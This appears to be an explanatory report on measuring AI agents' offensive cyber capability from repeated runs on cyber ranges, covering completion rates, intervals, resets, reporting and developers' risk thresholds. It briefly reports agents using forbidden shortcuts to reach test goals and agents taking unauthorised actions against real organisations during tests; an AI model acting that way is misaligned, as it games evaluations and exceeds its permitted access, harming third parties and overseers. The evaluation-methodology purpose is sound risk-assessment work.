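Unlike a lost run, a run that reaches its token limit counts as a failure to finish within that limit, because the limit is part of the test. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, reported that Kimi K3 completed one run in ten within the standard limit of 100 million tokens. Leaving out runs that reach the limit would inflate the completion rate. If an agent finishes three runs, gives up in two and runs out of tokens in five, its rate would appear to be three in five instead of three in ten. The report should still say how many failures ended at the limit.

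Evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, they might repeat a test until the model completes the range and then stop. If the true completion rate is 20%, this would produce an average estimate of about 40%, because an early success ends the test before more failures can be recorded. Evaluators who stop at the first success should report that they did.

### Successes that break the rules

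An agent can reach the goal in a way the test forbids, for example by finding the answer in a file the evaluators forgot to remove. Suppose it reaches the goal in five of ten runs but uses a forbidden shortcut in two of those five. The clearest report gives both counts: five of ten runs reached the goal, and three did so within the rules.

Counting the two shortcut attempts as successes overstates the ability the evaluators wanted to test if the agent could not have succeeded any other way, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the agent stopped once it had the answer and might have found a permitted route without the shortcut. Removing the shortcut and rerunning all ten attempts under the same conditions would give better evidence.

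To find shortcuts, evaluators have to read the records of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones. Agents sometimes go outside the limits of a test. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports that agents with open internet access took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 AISI test runs in July 2026.

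### Changes left over from earlier runs

The interval and test calculations for a single range hold only if evaluators restore the network between runs.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, gave a set of CTFs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The researchers treat this mainly as a security risk, since a real attacker could exploit a system that its owners had not fully repaired after an earlier attack. It also means that the second model's time and cost do not fairly measure what it could do from a fresh start.

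Leftover changes could distort a completion count even more. Suppose the first of ten runs succeeds and leaves open a route to the goal, which the other nine then follow. The evaluators would record ten successes in ten, with an interval of 69% to 100%. But only the first run tested the original task, and one success in one run gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

Evaluators can prevent this by rebuilding the whole network from a saved copy before every run and deleting any notes the agent kept. If they test several models, they should also mix up the order, so that any change they missed doesn't always help the same model. A string of successes late in the sequence or steadily faster runs would be a reason to check the reset.

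### What a report should state

A report on repeated runs should state:

- the exact model version, the agent software and whether safeguards were active
- the task, the agent's starting access and what counts as success
- the limit on tokens, time or money
- how many runs the evaluators planned, started and left out, and why
- the number of completions, with a named type of interval
- how far each failed run got and how it ended
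- whether the evaluators reset the environment between runs and checked successes for forbidden shortcuts
- whether the result applies to one task or to a wider group of tasks.

For GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, a short statement based on the results from AISI could read as follows:

With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 12 runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 72% to 100% excluding that run, or 62% to almost 100% counting it as a failure. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The confidence intervals apply only to this network, which had no human defenders and, because of a configuration error, gave the model more initial access than intended.

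A full report would also describe the agent software, the budget, and the checks on resets and shortcuts. It could omit how far failed runs got, because every run that the fault did not interrupt reached the goal.

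## What completion counts say about the limit of a model's ability

A confidence interval describes how often a model would succeed under the conditions of one test. People who assess risk usually want to know the model's capability ceiling, the most it could achieve on that kind of task with the best budget, agent software and number of attempts. No evaluation measures this ceiling directly, and the information a completion count gives about it depends on whether the model completed none, some or all of its runs.

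### No completions

A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. On The Last Ones, at about $85 per full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost about $5,000. For a model that succeeds in 1% of runs, the evaluator would need 299 runs for the same chance, which would cost about $25,000.

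Such low rates can matter because some models are cheap to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, costs $1.19 per full-length run. If a model at that price had a 1% chance of finishing, an attacker would pay about $120 per success on average, but an evaluator who ran it ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success.

Repeating a test makes the estimated success rate more precise only for the conditions tested. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint, for example, would probably have failed all 1,000 runs if it had attempted The Last Ones that many times with 10 million tokens per run. An evaluator could then be confident that its success rate at that budget was below about 0.3%. That bound would not apply at 100 million tokens, where the checkpoint finished three of ten runs.

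OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because agent software and prompting methods keep improving after the test.

Some failures come from the test itself. ExploitGym asks a model to exploit 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its designers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the required attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Failing on the rest, even repeatedly, is not evidence about the limit of a model's ability.

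### Some completions

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete a task under the tested conditions. AISI's April conclusion likewise described a minimum ability. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* quotes the institute as writing that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had gained access.

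Mixed results also help to identify the limit of a model's ability, because tasks that a model solves only some of the time are usually close to the hardest it can solve.

The limit of a model's ability can be a very wide band of difficulty in which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On METR's logistic curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons imply about 90% success on software tasks that take a person seven minutes and 10% on tasks that take almost nine hours. A 30% completion rate on a single cyber range marks one point in such a band, so evaluators need easier and harder ranges to find where the band begins and ends.

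A few mixed results are due to chance rather than difficulty. If an agent has to choose between two equally plausible routes, and the wrong one permanently locks it out, even a much more capable agent would finish only about half its runs.

### Only completions

When a model completes every run, the limit of its ability is above the level the test measures, and the count doesn't show how far above. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in part of a web browser. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog. The post argues that a perfect score shows only that the test is exhausted.

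The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible causes. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, or Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the older ones. If so, the perfect score partly reflected memory and was a poor measure of even the model's current ability.

Thesis9 reports that AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve those results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

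Sceptics point out that there were no defenders and that the misconfigured network gave the agents a head start. Zorz lists further limits from AISI's own report. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly on simulated machines, the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the goal was narrow.

AISI and the sceptics can both be right, because the Astra models may be capable of much more than they did on Zero Energy and still fail every time on a network with a security team and the missing protections. The 12 completions in 12 runs show a minimum level of ability on networks like Zero Energy, not on company networks in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

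### Retries and the risk of detection

The main argument for judging a model's danger by its best run is that an attacker can easily retry after a failure. But a failure may also alert defenders, which is the main argument for judging the danger by how consistently the model succeeds.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that defenders stop the attacker for good after a failure. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes being stopped and is back where they started. The chance of eventual success, E, is therefore:

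E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

Solving for E gives:

E = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the chance of eventual success is 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of success per attempt | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

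If defenders never stop an attacker, every model with some chance of success eventually succeeds, so its best run is the right standard. If they always stop the attacker after one failure, the chance of eventual success, E, equals the single-run success rate, p. Detection makes the most difference for unreliable models. Raising d, the chance that defenders stop the attacker after a failed run, from 1% to 50% cuts eventual success from 84% to 10% for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, but only from 99.9% to 95% for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

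The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p and d stay the same, and that the attacker can continue indefinitely. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half. Its average is still 30%, but with d at 10% its eventual success rate is 47%, not 81%, because retries never succeed on half the networks. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better than the formula predicts.

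The formula also leaves out defenders who interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. If they permanently stop a share s of those attempts, eventual success falls to (1 − s) times the original figure. For p = 0.3, d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it falls from 46% to 23%. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, s matters far more than d because the model had no failed runs to retry. However, a test without defenders provides no estimate of s.

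Good estimates of d are scarce too. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency gained domain-level control, which covers a network's central accounts, at two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a rate, and human testers may be better than AI agents at staying hidden. Still, the case suggests that d can be low even at organisations with a security team.

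Even a high d protects only the network under attack. An attacker who gets one try at each of 100 organisations, with a 5% chance at each, will breach five on average and will almost certainly breach at least one. An unreliable agent is therefore useful to a criminal who would accept any victim, but not to a spy who needs access to one particular company.

Reports of real attacks give some support to the best-run standard, since persistence and low cost make retries worthwhile. In September 2026, security agencies had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of software patches, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency saw more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber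 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

A developer can lower p in the formula by making the model refuse requests, and can raise d by closing the attacker's account. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests where users tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither safeguard works well when attackers control their own copy of an open-weight model.

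### Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos

The public argument over Claude Mythos Preview shows how the choice of test can hide a difference in ability. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe and matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared both models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

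Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. In others, both models scored near the maximum, so the benchmark could not separate them, though newer and harder benchmarks did.

The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a weakness once it has been found. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding weaknesses. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities found across 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

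The number of flaws a company finds in its code, like the best result from repeated test runs, depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. A company that searches its code thousands of times will find flaws that each search has only a small chance of finding.

Epoch AI's index also mixes different standards of success. Most of its scores are averages over single attempts, but some count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeded. For AISI's ranges, it uses the average number of steps completed. AISI had not published that average for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on Cooling Tower, so the first three completions of that range by any model had no effect on the index.

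Epoch AI reports that the other models each had no completions in ten attempts at Cooling Tower. Comparing that with the newer checkpoint's three completions in ten attempts, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21, so these counts alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint has a higher success rate than any one of the others. They still prove that it can complete Cooling Tower, because a single success would have been enough.

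### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A developer can use completion counts to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

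Neither definition includes a success rate. A single lucky success would not meet the requirement for zero-days in "many" systems, but one success against each system could. The requirement for an end-to-end attack concerns what a model "can" do, so one or two successes would satisfy a literal reading of it. A partial attack would not, even if the model completed nearly every step on every run.

OpenAI's tests also tend to measure whether a model can succeed at least once. Its range scores count a scenario as passed if any of 16 runs succeeds, so a model with a 5% chance of success per run would pass a given scenario 56% of the time. Its CTF scores estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI applies the same standard when it tests whether users can trick Astra into giving harmful help. If users get n attempts, Astra passes only if all n fail.

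OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but no score triggers the Critical rating automatically. Its safety advisers also judge the rest of the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the new model's preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By 3 September, when it published the system card, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

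Outside evaluators differ on how far their results support that rating. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers Zero Energy evidence for it, because the models devised a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The evaluators disagree mainly about how well protected a target must be to count as hardened, which the threshold does not specify. Zero Energy lacked some protections that a well-run network would have.

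The Astra models met both the at-least-once standard and the consistency standard on Zero Energy, so the choice between them does not affect that result. It would matter for a result like Kimi K3.1 Pro's single completion of Doing Life Advanced. That model would count as able to attack such a network under the at-least-once standard, but not yet under the consistency standard. For a policy meant to prevent rare and very severe harm, the at-least-once standard seems safer, provided that evaluators also publish the success rate.

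### Whether an older model's failures predict its successor's

Newer models soon solved several scenarios that earlier models had always failed. GPT-5.4 solved five of Irregular's full scenarios after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but GPT-6 Astra, released only about two months later, succeeded in every completed run.

Scores on isolated tasks have risen just as quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

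These examples are a biased sample because evaluators are more likely to announce a first success than another failure. Irregular's FrontierCyber results allow a better test because they cover a fixed set of 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 of them, leaving 192 unsolved, and Astra solved 86. At most 34 of Astra's 86 were challenges Sol also solved, so Astra solved between 52 (27%) and 86 (45%) of the 192 that Sol did not.

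A failure by Sol was a weak guide to whether its successor, Astra, would fail. When Sol failed a challenge, Astra also failed it between 55% and 73% of the time. Astra failed 62% of all the challenges, so knowing that Sol had failed one would raise the estimated chance of Astra failing by at most 11 percentage points.

Some failures persist, including in FrontierCyber's Elite band and on two of OpenAI's range scenarios, and success on Irregular's evasion tasks has barely changed. Failures seem more likely to last when a model lacks one specific skill than when it can do each part of an attack but loses track of the whole, though there are too few cases to be confident.

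The number of steps completed on a range can give some warning that a model will soon finish that range, but not that it will finish others. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones shortly before Mythos Preview finished it. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on The Last Ones was close to full completion, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced, but it still failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

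AISI's forecasts have been too cautious. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI has repeatedly revised them upwards this year and that it expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Open-weight models also catch up with closed models quickly. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's isolated tasks, and open models trailed by about seven months on The Last Ones. If the delay were similar on Zero Energy, an open-weight model would first solve it between about January and April 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that later open-weight models will fail too.
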